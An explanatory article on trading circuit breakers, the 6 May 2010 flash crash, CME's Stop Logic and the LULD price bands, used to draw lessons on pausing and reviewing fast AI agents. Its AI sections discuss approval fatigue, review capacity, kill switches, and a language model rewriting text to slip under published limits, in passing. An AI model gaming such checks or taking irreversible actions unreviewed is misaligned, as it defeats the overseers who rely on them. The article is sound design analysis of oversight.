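# Circuit breakers, kill switches and speed bumps: what algorithmic trading teaches about checking AI agents that act faster than people can review

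## Why fast machines need checks that do not wait for a person

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to choose, price and send orders for shares, futures and other securities, with no person approving each order. It makes up most of the trading in large stock markets. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites an estimate of 92% of US share volume for 2019. A faulty program can lose a lot of money or move a price sharply before anyone notices, so exchanges and regulators have built checks that act automatically. They added or tightened many of these checks after the flash crash in US shares on 6 May 2010. A flash crash is a steep fall in price, unexplained by news about value, that reverses within minutes.

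Companies that run AI agents now face a similar difficulty. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model in a loop, where it plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and begins again. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command or sending a payment, and feeds the outcome back as input. A chatbot that returns a single answer has no such loop, so it is not an agent in this sense. The harness can also include checkpoints where the loop stops until a person approves the next action. Whether a person can keep up depends largely on how often the loop reaches a checkpoint and how long each review takes.

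### How an order book sets a price

*What really causes large price changes?*, by Farmer, Gillemot and colleagues, describes the continuous double auction that most modern exchanges use to match buyers and sellers. A patient trader sends a limit order, which specifies a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody will trade at that price yet, the exchange keeps the order on a list called the order book. An impatient trader sends a market order to trade a given quantity immediately at the best price in the book. The best bid is the highest price any buyer in the book will pay, the best offer is the lowest price any seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them. The exchange matches market orders with the best-priced limit orders first and, among those at the same price, with the oldest first.

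Suppose the best offer is 200 shares at $60 and the next is 300 shares at $60.25. A market order to buy 250 shares takes all 200 at $60 and 50 at $60.25, so the buyer pays $60.05 on average and the best offer rises to $60.25. If the next seller had asked $66, the same order would have pushed the best offer up by 10%. The two cases differ in liquidity, the amount that traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much.

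Farmer and his co-authors tested whether the size of the order or the state of the book matters more, using some 40 million orders and cancellations in 16 heavily traded London stocks from 1999 to 2002. They found that large price changes had almost nothing to do with large orders. They happened when the price levels just behind the best price were empty, so an ordinary order that used up the best quote made the price jump across the gap. Such gaps are common because order books hold few orders. Even a heavily traded stock typically had only about 30 on each side. *Large stock price changes*, a study of US data from 1997 and 2002, came to the same conclusion about moves of more than five standard deviations. Cancelling an order can therefore move a price, just as selling can.

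Some order types add to the danger. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, warn small investors in *Understanding Order Types* that a market order does not guarantee a price. They also describe the stop order, which becomes a market order once the price reaches a level the investor has set. A falling price can therefore trigger more selling when there are already few buy orders.

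Henrichs and his co-authors searched 100 liquid US stocks for very fast jumps, which they defined as price moves of more than 0.8% in one direction, over more than ten trades, in under 1.5 seconds. They found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although 444 of the 2021 jumps were in one stock, American Airlines, on a single day. The spread tended to widen before a jump began. They think the most likely mechanism is that cancellations create a brief shortage of limit orders, which a market order then exposes. This mechanism works the same way whether the trader is a person or a program, so speed may not cause these jumps, but it does determine who can respond to them.

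### Too late to look, too much to look at

Human review of a fast system can fail because the harm is done before anyone looks. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to see that her king is in checkmate, and that in many activities people need at least about one second to notice a cue and physically react. The same study counted 18,520 price jumps of under 1.5 seconds between 2006 and 2011, and two of its examples lasted only 25 milliseconds each. Johnson and his colleagues attribute the jumps to crowds of programs following the same strategy, though this explanation does not fit well with later evidence on thin order books. Whatever the cause, no trader could have stepped in. An AI agent can create the same problem with a single action, such as deleting a database or sending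 a payment.

Review can also fail when there are more actions than people can examine, even if each one is harmless or slow. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents already produce intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them. Users who approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. The paper is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, but the risk it describes is serious because approvals continue to appear in the log after users have stopped scrutinizing what they approve.

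Consider a company whose fleet of agents takes 1,000 actions a minute, and a reviewer who can check two actions a minute. Checking everything takes 1,000 ÷ 2 = 500 reviewers, all at work at the same moment. If the fleet runs day and night and each reviewer works a 40-hour week, the company needs 2,100 of them before anyone takes a holiday. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions such as patent offices and courts, puts the condition in general form:

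V × L ≤ C

Here V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the reviewer time each item needs, and C is the reviewer time available. In the example, V is 1,000 and L is half a minute, so every minute brings 500 minutes of review work. Even 500 reviewers would fall behind in practice, because agents act at an uneven rate and reviewers with no spare time could never clear the backlog from a busy spell.

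If the company delays the agents' actions instead of hiring more reviewers, its one reviewer still cannot keep up. Suppose it holds every action for ten minutes before it takes effect. At any moment 10,000 actions are pending, and in those ten minutes the reviewer checks 20. The other 9,980 take effect unchecked, so the reviewer checks 0.2% of actions, the same share as without the delay. If the company instead holds each action until the reviewer approves it, the backlog grows by 998 a minute. After one hour it stands at 59,880, and a new action must wait almost 21 days, even if the reviewer works around the clock.

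A fixed delay solves the latency problem when there are few actions to review. If an agent takes one consequential action a minute, the same reviewer has ample time to check it, provided the action has not already taken effect. A delay also has some value in the large fleet if the reviewer can stop all the agents at once on finding one bad action. A random sample of 20 actions has an 88% chance of including at least one faulty action when a tenth of all actions are faulty, but only an 18% chance when one in a hundred is. So a delay protects reasonably well against a fleet that makes many errors, but does little against rare ones. Reviewing every action would still take 500 people, with or without a delay.

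To bring that number down, the company must cut the rate of actions, the share that needs review, or the time each review takes. Cutting the time can make reviews worse. Naito points out that when a promotion gives patent examiners fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid on average. The company could instead cut the share by having an automatic rule clear 99% of actions and refer the rest. That would leave ten a minute, which slightly more than five reviewers could handle. But no person would see the other 990, so safety would depend on the automatic check.

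More staff or better tools only delay the overload if the volume keeps growing. On Naito's assumptions, doubling review capacity postpones it by 2.6 years when the load rises by 30% a year. *Queue & AI* (2026) reaches a compatible result by modelling a team that checks AI output, some of which later comes back as rework. If that workflow is overloaded, it becomes stable only if the AI reduces the total human attention the work demands. Neither paper calibrates its model on a real fleet of agents, but the arithmetic alone shows that people cannot review every action at machine volumes.

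### Five checks that markets use

Market operators have met both problems with rules that software applies on its own. Five of them recur:

- A halt stops all trading in a stock, or in a whole market, for a time after a price or an index has moved by a set amount.
- A price band bars trades at prices outside a set range around a reference price.
- A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones.
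- An order throttle caps the number of orders or messages that a participant may send in a given time.
- A speed bump is a deliberate delay between the sending of an instruction and its taking effect.

"Circuit breaker" is the broader term for any rule that automatically stops or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. The term also refers to a software-engineering pattern that cuts off calls to a failing service and to a method of training language models against harmful output, but neither is the subject here.

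Exchanges often combine these checks. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (2026) explains how Euronext, which runs the Paris stock exchange, uses a price band with a halt. When an order would push the price out of the band, the exchange either fills only the part of the order that can trade within the band or halts trading in the stock and restarts with an auction.

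Market speed bumps are far too short for human review. *Market Manipulation as a Security Problem* (2019) reports a delay of 350 microseconds at IEX, a US exchange, and one to three milliseconds in Toronto. The grandmaster's 650 milliseconds are more than 1,800 times as long as the IEX delay. Speed bumps weaken tactics that depend on being a fraction of a millisecond faster than other programs.

### Four questions to put to any automatic check

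A trigger is the measured quantity, with its threshold, that sets off a check. To act before the harm, a check needs a quantity that changes first. Most market halts and bands use price, which is easy to measure but moves only as the damage happens. *Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023) models a halt that begins when liquidity falls below a floor, but notes that liquidity is hard to measure usefully, partly because it is unclear which levels of the order book to count. Price bands are the more practical substitute. The widening spreads that Henrichs and his co-authors observed suggest that an earlier signal exists on average, but it varied widely from stock to stock, and a threshold tight enough to catch most jumps might also stop a good deal of ordinary trading. An AI agent outside a market has no price attached to its actions, so its operator must find another quantity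 to watch.

A trigger is of little use without a control point, a place through which every action must pass and where a check can block it. Markets have several. FIA, a futures industry trade body, notes in its slides on exchange risk controls that firms and exchanges can place checks at the trader, the broker or the exchange itself. Its later guidance, *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), opens with pre-trade controls, including limits on the size of an order and on the position a firm may build up in a day. An order must reach the exchange to trade there, so a check along the way can stop it. But an AI agent may hold passwords for a dozen separate services, and blocking its access to one leaves the others open.

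A safe stop leaves matters no worse than continuing would and allows activity to resume. In a trading halt, the shares stay with their owners. *Critical Market Crashes* reports that the usual argument for halts is that they give brokers time to reach clients for new instructions or more collateral. But a halt also traps anyone who needs to sell. Stopping an AI agent can be worse. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) expresses doubt that kill switches and rollbacks will work where an agent's actions are irreversible. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. Before activity resumes, someone must also have the authority to decide that the cause of the stop is gone, and enough information to decide correctly.

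Last, participants who know the rule may change their behaviour to beat it. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins and so bring it on, a tendency known as the magnet effect. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that some of the largest cumulative losses in 1987 were in countries with strict circuit breakers, such as France, Switzerland and Israel. Those markets differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the rules made things worse. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) predicts that investors who know an exchange will cancel orders beyond a limit will place them exactly at the limit. Naito sees the same habit among people who submit documents for review, who write longer documents when the number is capped and denser ones when the length is capped. The human effort needed to find such workarounds used to limit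 them, but a language model can now rewrite a text to fit almost any published limit in moments.

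## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 and a five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was about 1,010 points, or 9%, below the previous day's close. The fall in stock index futures ended when an exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. The exchange and an official advisory committee both credited the pause with helping the price recover.

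The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC published on 30 September 2010. The CFTC regulates US futures markets. A futures contract fixes a price today for a purchase or sale at a later date. The contract at the centre of the crash was the E-mini, which tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and gains or loses $50 for each point the index moves. It trades only on a Chicago exchange that CME Group owns.

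### A program that sold faster as trading grew

Prices had been falling since the morning on news of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The staff did not name the company, but an anonymous source told the Associated Press that it was Waddell & Reed, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010). The company wanted to protect itself against losses on shares it owned, and a seller of futures gains when the index falls.

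The seller used a program whose only instruction was to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the contracts that all traders had exchanged in the previous minute, with no minimum price or minimum time. Such a rule is based on the idea that a busy market can absorb more selling. That is often true on an ordinary day, but volume also rises when people are trying to leave the market.

CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) gives E-mini volume for each five minutes of that half-hour, enough to estimate how the program's target moved.

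| Time (pm) | Contracts traded | Average per minute | 9% of that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30 to 2:35 | 73,880 | 14,776 | 1,330 |
| 2:35 to 2:40 | 161,723 | 32,345 | 2,911 |
| 2:40 to 2:45 | 247,653 | 49,531 | 4,458 |
| 2:45 to 2:50 | 276,094 | 55,219 | 4,970 |

The target more than tripled in 15 minutes while the price was falling. At these rates the program would have sold roughly 69,000 contracts by 2:51, about when the seller actually finished. In the 12 months before the crash, the same company had made a sale at least as large using both manual orders and programs that also took account of price and time. According to the staff, the first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours.

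Under this rule, the program could also raise its own sales target, because its sales, and any resale of the same contracts, counted as volume. Suppose it sells 1,000 contracts in one minute and other traders resell them until they account for 15,000 contracts of volume. The next minute's target is 9% of 15,000, or 1,350, even if no new investor has traded.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding large positions. Once they had bought as much as they were willing to hold, they began to sell too. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The staff called this "hot potato" trading because the same contracts passed rapidly from one firm to the next.

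Meanwhile the buy orders in the E-mini book had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning. Those orders would have covered roughly 1,100 contracts, or 13 seconds of selling at the program's pace. Liquidity had almost gone, but the program measured only volume, which was near its peak.

### What Stop Logic computed

CME's electronic trading system, Globex, had a check for one particular way in which a thin market can collapse. Stop orders turn into market orders as the price falls, so where buyers are few, the first pushes the price down to the level of the next, which pushes it down further. CME's check, Stop Logic, looks for this chain before it runs its course. The chairman of CME Group set out its workings to Congress five days after the crash, and Duffy (2010), in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, gives the E-mini settings as six index points and five seconds.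 The check works as follows:

1. A trade takes place at a price that would activate waiting stop orders.
2. The system works out the prices at which those orders would trade and compares them with a permitted range, six points either way for the E-mini.
3. If the prices fall within the range, trading continues. If they fall outside it, the system stops matching orders for five seconds. During that time traders can cancel or change their orders and enter new ones with a price limit, but they cannot enter market orders.
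4. The system then reopens the market if the orders now in the book give an acceptable price. Otherwise it widens the range and pauses again.

*Velocity Logic*, CME Group's client documentation for a related check, describes the last step in more detail. The system calculates the price at which the market would reopen and repeats the pause until that price falls within the range or the system reaches a maximum number of rounds.

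Six points was a little under 0.6% of the index at the time. CME also used six points as its "no-bust range", the distance within which it would normally refuse to cancel a trade. Stop Logic therefore paused the market before it could produce trades that CME might later have to cancel.

According to Duffy's account, by the last second before the pause even a little selling could push the price down sharply. The E-mini was trading just under 1,070 when several sellers took it down to 1,062. That activated a stop order for 150 contracts, which moved the price to 1,058.25. This fall activated a second stop order for 150 contracts, which moved the price to 1,056. The two orders totaled 300 contracts, in a market that was trading about 55,000 a minute. In all, the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts, and the spread widened from its normal quarter of a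 point to 6.5 points.

At 2:45:28 Stop Logic paused the market for five seconds. During the pause, no stop order could activate another, and the selling program could not trade. Buyers could place orders without the risk that the price would move again before the orders arrived. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the E-mini had reached 1,097.

The much better-known circuit breaker for the whole stock market did not trigger that afternoon. Under the rules of the time, a 10% fall in the Dow halted trading only if it came before 2:30 pm. After that, only a 20% fall would. These thresholds were meant for a very bad day, while Stop Logic responded to the state of the order book over the next few trades. But Stop Logic did not detect the large seller or the disappearance of buyers over the previous ten minutes, and it acted after most of the fall in the futures price had already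 happened.

### Why individual stocks kept falling

The pause applied only to futures. US shares trade on many exchanges, and on the day of the crash no rule halted trading in an individual falling stock across all of them. According to CME Group's timings, 3M's shares reached their low 19 seconds after the futures began to recover. Procter & Gamble's reached theirs after 107 seconds, and those of the consulting firm Accenture after 146 seconds, by which time some of its shares had sold for one cent each.

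Part of the explanation is that buyers had left and could not come back quickly. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses that shut down their programs when prices moved too far or data looked unreliable. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) notes that many of these programs then stayed off until senior staff reviewed and restarted them by hand. Each firm's decision was prudent for the firm, but together these decisions removed most of the buying from hundreds of stocks for several minutes.

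CME Group put more weight on a mechanism at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). When a stock moved too fast, the NYSE temporarily slowed automatic trading in it so that more orders could arrive. Sellers in a hurry could still send their orders to other exchanges, which carried on as normal but had even fewer buyers. This sequence fits Procter & Gamble and Accenture, which both hit their lows after the NYSE had slowed them, but not 3M, which by CME's own times hit its low almost five minutes before the NYSE stepped in. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published that May, left the matter open, since some market participants thought the slowdown had drawn in buyers and so reduced the fall. CME also had a commercial reason to blame the stock market.

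The prices of one cent came from "stub quotes". Exchanges required some dealers, known as market makers, to offer both to buy and to sell at all times. A dealer who did not want to trade could meet the rule with quotes that nobody expected to be filled, such as a bid of a cent or an offer of $100,000. Once every genuine bid had gone, market orders to sell were filled at the stub price.

According to the preliminary report, about 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 price. Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of securities and trade like a single share, made up about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more.

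### Trades undone after the fact

That evening the stock exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 pm at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. The staff counted more than 20,000 such trades, in more than 300 securities. CME cancelled no futures trades.

The 60% line was arbitrary. If a stock stood at $40 at 2:40, an investor who sold it at $15.90 a few minutes later got the shares back, while one who sold at $16.10 had to accept the loss. The larger problem was that the exchanges drew the line only after the crash. If someone bought a stock at $15 during the crash and resold it at $35, the exchange could cancel the purchase but not the sale, leaving them owing shares to the second buyer. The people most exposed were those willing to buy when nobody else would. The advisory committee concluded that uncertainty about which trades would stand had made traders less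 willing to take part. Futures traders, by contrast, knew the six-point range beforehand.

Cancelling trades also worked only because both sides of each trade were on record and the shares were easy to return. Few of the actions an AI agent takes outside a market have a counterparty, a record and an exchange that can reverse them.

### The dispute over the cause

The staff report describes a large seller in an already nervous market, followed by a loss of liquidity in futures and then in individual stocks. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded from the report that there was no single culprit. Much of the press coverage more simply blamed the selling program.

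CME Group rejected that reading. Its reviewers had found nothing abnormal in the futures trading, and it suspected the stock exchanges' differing rules instead. The program sold almost all of its 75,000 contracts within 20 minutes, and much of the volume in those minutes was hot-potato trading, so it is not very informative that the contracts made up only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry doubted that the hot-potato trading mattered either.

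*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko and colleagues, 2017) is the most detailed study of the high-frequency firms. The researchers used the exchange's records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with a code for each account, and sorted the accounts by how they traded. During the crash, the high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the three days before it, buying and selling in large quantities, holding little and getting rid of it quickly. The researchers conclude that these traders did not cause the crash, though in an earlier version they judged that the firms' response to the selling had made the price swings worse. According to slides for the paper, opportunistic traders eventually took the contracts in return for a very large discount, and then long-term investors bought and pushed the price back up. These findings agree with the staff report on most points, as expected, since both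 use the same trading records.

In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a British futures trader, with spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. According to the complaints, his program kept large E-mini sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them as the price moved, so that other traders saw heavy selling interest that was not genuine. On 6 May 2010 it ran for more than two hours, with orders worth close to $200 million at times. The CFTC alleged that these orders contributed to the imbalance behind the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016.

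The plea established that he had spoofed the market, but no trial tested whether he had helped to cause the crash. He is unlikely to have played a leading role, because by the authorities' own account he switched the program off at about 2:40 pm, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar tactics on many other days without a crash. His orders may have weakened the market somewhat further, but the large seller and the shortage of buyers explain far more of what happened between 2:40 and 2:45.

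Stop Logic only compared the waiting stop orders with the bids in the book, so it worked without anyone knowing who was selling or why. A check that had to identify the cause first would have been useless, because specialists with complete records were still arguing about the cause years later.

### How much one rebound can prove

The case that the pause worked is that the futures price had been falling steeply, stopped falling when trading stopped, and rose by about 40 points in the three minutes after trading resumed. The case is stronger because, according to the preliminary report, the large seller kept selling while the price recovered. If the program held to its 9% rule, it was selling faster after the pause than before. So the price recovered because enough buyers had returned to absorb the original selling, not because that selling had ended.

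It is harder to say whether buyers returned because of the pause. A check that acts only at extreme moments will often come just before a recovery, because sharp falls caused by missing buyers tend to reverse anyway. In his own testimony, Duffy mentions "renewed buying from multiple firms" at 1,056, the lowest price, and places it before the pause. If those buyers had already arrived, the pause may have helped a recovery that had begun without it.

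The timing of the recovery in SPY, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500, does not show whether the market would have turned without the pause. SPY traded on the stock exchanges, where no five-second pause applied, and CME Group put its turning point at about the same moment as that of the futures. But traders who deal in both watch the futures price and adjust their SPY orders to match within a fraction of a second, so SPY would have turned at that moment even if the pause had caused the whole recovery.

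A better test would use many pauses. Stop Logic had stopped the E-mini several times before, including during the financial crisis in autumn 2008. A researcher could compare falls that just crossed the six-point limit with falls that just missed it, to see whether prices recovered sooner after a pause. The official reports contain no such comparison. On 6 May, a very short pause came before a recovery and did no visible harm. The events of that day suggest a plausible reason why such a pause would help, but they are not enough to establish how much of the recovery was due to it.

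In its response to the staff report, CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in all stock markets. By then, regulators and exchanges had begun to introduce trading halts for individual stocks. These halts last minutes instead of seconds.

The advisory committee, whose members included the economists Robert Engle, Maureen O'Hara and Joseph Stiglitz, agreed that the pause had worked on 6 May but doubted that five seconds would always be enough. Its first concern was a fall driven by real news, such as a war or a bank failure. Buyers then need time to work out what shares are now worth, which most programs cannot do, whereas a few seconds may be enough for programs to detect a bargain when buyers are only briefly missing. The committee also feared "cascading limits", in which the market pauses, reopens lower with a wider range and pauses again, each time too briefly for people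 to respond. And if the fast trading programs in futures had switched themselves off, as many did in shares, people would have had to restart them, which takes much longer than five seconds. The committee therefore asked the CFTC and the exchanges to consider a second, longer pause if the first brings in no buyers.

### Who steps in when an AI agent is paused

The trigger is the part of Stop Logic that carries over most easily to AI agents. It calculated the effect of the waiting orders before letting them execute, and software around an agent can sometimes do the same. For example, before running a command to delete files, the software can count the matching files and stop if there are more than 500. The operator doesn't need to know why the agent is trying to delete them. This works only for actions whose effects software can calculate in advance, such as deletions and payments, and not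 for actions like emailing a customer.

The five-second pause itself is much harder to copy. It helped only by giving other traders time to act, and those traders had everything they needed to do so. They were already connected to the exchange, they could get most of the information they needed from one number, and they could profit. Anyone who bought a contract at 1,056.75 and sold it three minutes later at 1,097 made about $2,000. CME did not have to employ these traders or even know who they were.

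When an AI agent stops halfway through a task, usually only the operator's own staff can step in, whereas many traders can respond to a pause in a market. The staff must read what the agent has done, work out what it was about to do and decide whether to let it continue. That takes minutes at best, and they don't have a trader's financial incentive to act first. If no one is available, a five-second pause only delays the agent's next action.

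A second AI system could review the agent quickly enough during a pause. But a reviewer built on the same model may make the same mistake or stop for the same reason, much as the trading firms' separate safety rules all shut their programs down within minutes of each other. The operator therefore has to decide in advance who or what will respond to a pause, and make the pause long enough for a response. The agent should stay stopped until it gets one.

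## Price bands and trading halts in US stock markets after 2010

Five weeks after the flash crash, the SEC (2010) approved a circuit breaker for individual stocks. If a stock's price moved by 10% or more within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. Sellers could no longer avoid a halt on one exchange by going to another, as they had on 6 May. The rule first covered S&P 500 stocks. That September the SEC (2010) extended it to the Russell 1000, a broader index of large companies, and to some exchange-traded funds. By April 2013 the exchanges had begun to replace it with limit up-limit down (LULD), which blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading in a stock only if its price stays at the edge of the band.

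### Why a band replaced the halt

The 2010 breaker reacted to trades that had already happened, so one mistaken trade could set it off. Moore (2010), in *Circuit breakers, yes. But how about the market breakers?*, describes the earliest cases. The breaker first halted a stock in mid-June, when shares in the Washington Post Company jumped from $460 to $919.18. The exchange attributed the jump to an error and canceled the trades. About two weeks later, Citigroup was trading at around $3.80 when a trade went through at $3.31, and the New York Stock Exchange canceled that trade too.

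In both cases the exchange let the bad trade through, stopped everyone else from trading, and then had to undo the trade by hand. Moore thought the breaker had worked well and spared Citigroup a much larger fall. But exchanges could cancel a mistaken trade without a halt, as they did that same week when Boeing's price dropped from $68.77 to $38.77, two prices that differ by a single digit.

A price band prevents erroneous trades far from the recent price. With a 5% band around the prices just before each error, no exchange could have executed a trade in Washington Post shares above $483 or in Citigroup shares below $3.61. Trading within the band could have continued.

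A band alone has the opposite weakness: if a company announces that it is close to bankruptcy, a fixed band would keep buyers and sellers from trading at the new, much lower price. LULD therefore combines the band with a pause and an auction, which let the price move a long way if the change is genuine. According to the SEC, the exchanges filed the plan in April 2011 to replace the single-stock breaker. The SEC approved a trial in 2012 and made the plan permanent in 2019.

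### The rule in full

The current text of the plan, in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), divides stocks and exchange-traded funds into two tiers. Tier 1 covers the stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, plus exchange-traded funds with more than $2 million of trading on an average day. Tier 2 covers almost all other listed stocks and funds. The width of the price band depends on the tier and the previous day's closing price.

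| Previous close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

These widths double in the last 25 minutes of the day for all Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks priced at $3 or less. They also doubled in the first 15 minutes until a change that the SEC approved in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). Leveraged funds, which aim to multiply an index's daily moves, have proportionally wider bands. A fund that aims to triple those moves has a band of 30% instead of 10%.

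During normal trading hours, from 9:30 am to 4:00 pm, the rule works as follows:

1. Two data processors collect trades from all the exchanges and calculate each stock's average price over the last five minutes. This average is the reference price. It is a simple mean, so a small trade counts as much as a large one.
2. The processors add and subtract the percentage in the table and publish the two bands. They change the reference price only when the average has moved by at least 1%, and they keep each new one for at least 30 seconds.
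3. Every trading venue must block trades outside the bands. Auctions that open, reopen or close trading on the stock's main exchange are exempt.
4. If the best offer in the market falls to the lower band, or the best bid rises to the upper band, the stock enters a "limit state". The processors stop updating the bands.
5. The limit state ends if, within 15 seconds, traders fill or cancel every order at the band. The processors then publish new bands. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which applies everywhere.
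6. No one can trade during the pause, but bids and offers remain visible. After five minutes the listing exchange tries to reopen the stock with an auction, in which all trades take place at one price. That price becomes the next reference price, and other venues must wait for new bands before they resume. If the pause runs into the last ten minutes of the day, the stock trades again only at the closing auction.

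The automatic pause requires someone to offer shares at the lower band. If buyers withdraw and the best bid falls below that band while sellers keep asking a normal price, the stock is in what the plan calls a "straddle state". The listing exchange may then pause trading in the stock, but it doesn't have to.

### A $100 stock, second by second

For example, a Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $100 has bands at $95 and $105. A trader sends an order to sell 50,000 shares when buyers want only 30,000 at $95 or more.

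| Time | What happens | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | The sell order arrives and starts to fill at just under $100. | $95 and $105 |
| 11:00:01 | All 30,000 shares' worth of bids are gone. The next bid is $94.50, where no venue may trade, so the exchange shows the other 20,000 shares as an offer at $95. The limit state begins. | Frozen |
| 11:00:02 to 11:00:15 | New buyers take 12,000 shares at $95. | Frozen |
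| 11:00:16 | The last 8,000 shares are still for sale, so the listing exchange declares a pause. | None |
| 11:05:16 | The auction fills orders at $97 and trading resumes. | $92.15 and $101.85 |

If buyers had taken all 20,000 shares by 11:00:15, trading would not have paused. The processors would have calculated a new five-minute average, including the trades at $95. An average of $99 would have given bands of $94.05 and $103.95.

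The auction could also have produced a much lower price, such as $88. The new bands would then have been $83.60 and $92.40, and the stock could have kept falling, because LULD does not limit how much a stock can lose in a day.

A price band also does not react to a steady decline. If a stock falls by 0.5% a minute, its reference price, a five-minute average, falls too, and the stock stays within about 3% of it. The stock can therefore lose 26% of its value in an hour without touching a 5% band. This is acceptable in a stock market because an hour gives investors time to notice the decline and decide whether the lower price is a bargain.

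### How often stocks reach the edge

The exchanges that run the plan publish yearly counts of limit states and trading pauses. According to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), stocks entered 97,195 limit states that year, and exchanges declared 10,763 pauses, or about 43 per trading day. The number of pauses was 11.1% of the number of limit states, so roughly nine limit states in ten ended without a pause.

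This ratio makes the 15-second wait look more successful than the data support, because one unstable stock can touch its band, recover and touch it again many times. In 2024, the committee's most volatile category for large companies covered only 28 cases, each of them one stock on one day. These cases averaged 135 limit states each, but fewer than one pause for every two cases. They account for about 5% of the year's limit states. The wait still clearly avoids many halts, since a rule that paused a stock as soon as it reached its band would have stopped trading in each of these stocks repeatedly.

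Most pauses affect smaller companies. The roughly 1,000 large companies in Tier 1 together had fewer than one pause a day in 2025, while Tier 2 companies with shares at $3 or more accounted for about 65% of all pauses. About 17% of pauses came in the first 15 minutes of the day, which make up only 4% of trading hours.

Straddle states were far more common, with more than a million in 2025. The committee considers them much less important than limit states because, in its view, they show only a wide gap between bids and offers, mostly at the start of the day. But according to its own figures, two-thirds of them occurred after the first 15 minutes. Some may be early signs that buyers have left, although pausing a stock for each one would be unworkable because there are so many.

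The committee concluded that the bands needed no adjustment for ordinary trading hours.

### When hundreds of stocks pause at once

On 24 August 2015, a sharp global fall in share prices reached the US market at the opening. Bourgaize Murray's *Revisiting Circuit Breakers in the Wake of Black Monday* cites a Wall Street Journal report that exchanges paused more than 1,200 stocks and exchange-traded funds, a number that probably includes repeated pauses in the same stocks. Luther Zhao, an analyst at the research firm Tabb Group, thought the pauses did little to stop the fall. He commented by 2:18 that afternoon, too soon for a proper study, but there is a good reason why pausing stocks separately can make a general fall worse.

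Trading pauses in individual stocks can lead to a pause in a fund that owns them. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its stocks, which they can see from moment to moment, but when some of the stocks stop trading, dealers have to guess what those are worth. Suppose a fund owns equal dollar amounts of ten stocks, exchanges have paused four of them, and a dealer fears that each of the four could reopen 20% lower. The fund might then be worth 8% less than its last known value. If the dealer lowers the bid by 8%, it falls outside the 5% band of a Tier 1 fund. Sellers who can't find a buyer may then lower their offers to the band, and the fund pauses too, even if the other six stocks are trading normally.

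A market-wide halt avoids this problem because the funds and the stocks they own stop trading together. The US already had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but its thresholds were too high for the flash crash to trigger it. The law firm Orrick reported that the SEC approved lower thresholds and shorter halts in 2012, along with LULD.

The revised breaker stopped trading in March 2020, when share prices fell steeply at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Unlike the flash crash, this fall followed real news, so no one could expect prices to recover within minutes. A halt could at most give people time to read the news and find cash. The prospect of a halt can also speed up selling before it begins, which is known as the magnet effect and happened in China in January 2016.

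### When the band itself is wrong

Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) depends on published price bands for each stock, and every venue relies on the same bands. In June 2024, a fault in the published bands let Berkshire Hathaway shares trade briefly at a tiny fraction of their normal price. LULD exists to prevent such trades, but venues that followed the faulty bands had no protection against them. The New York Stock Exchange canceled the trades.

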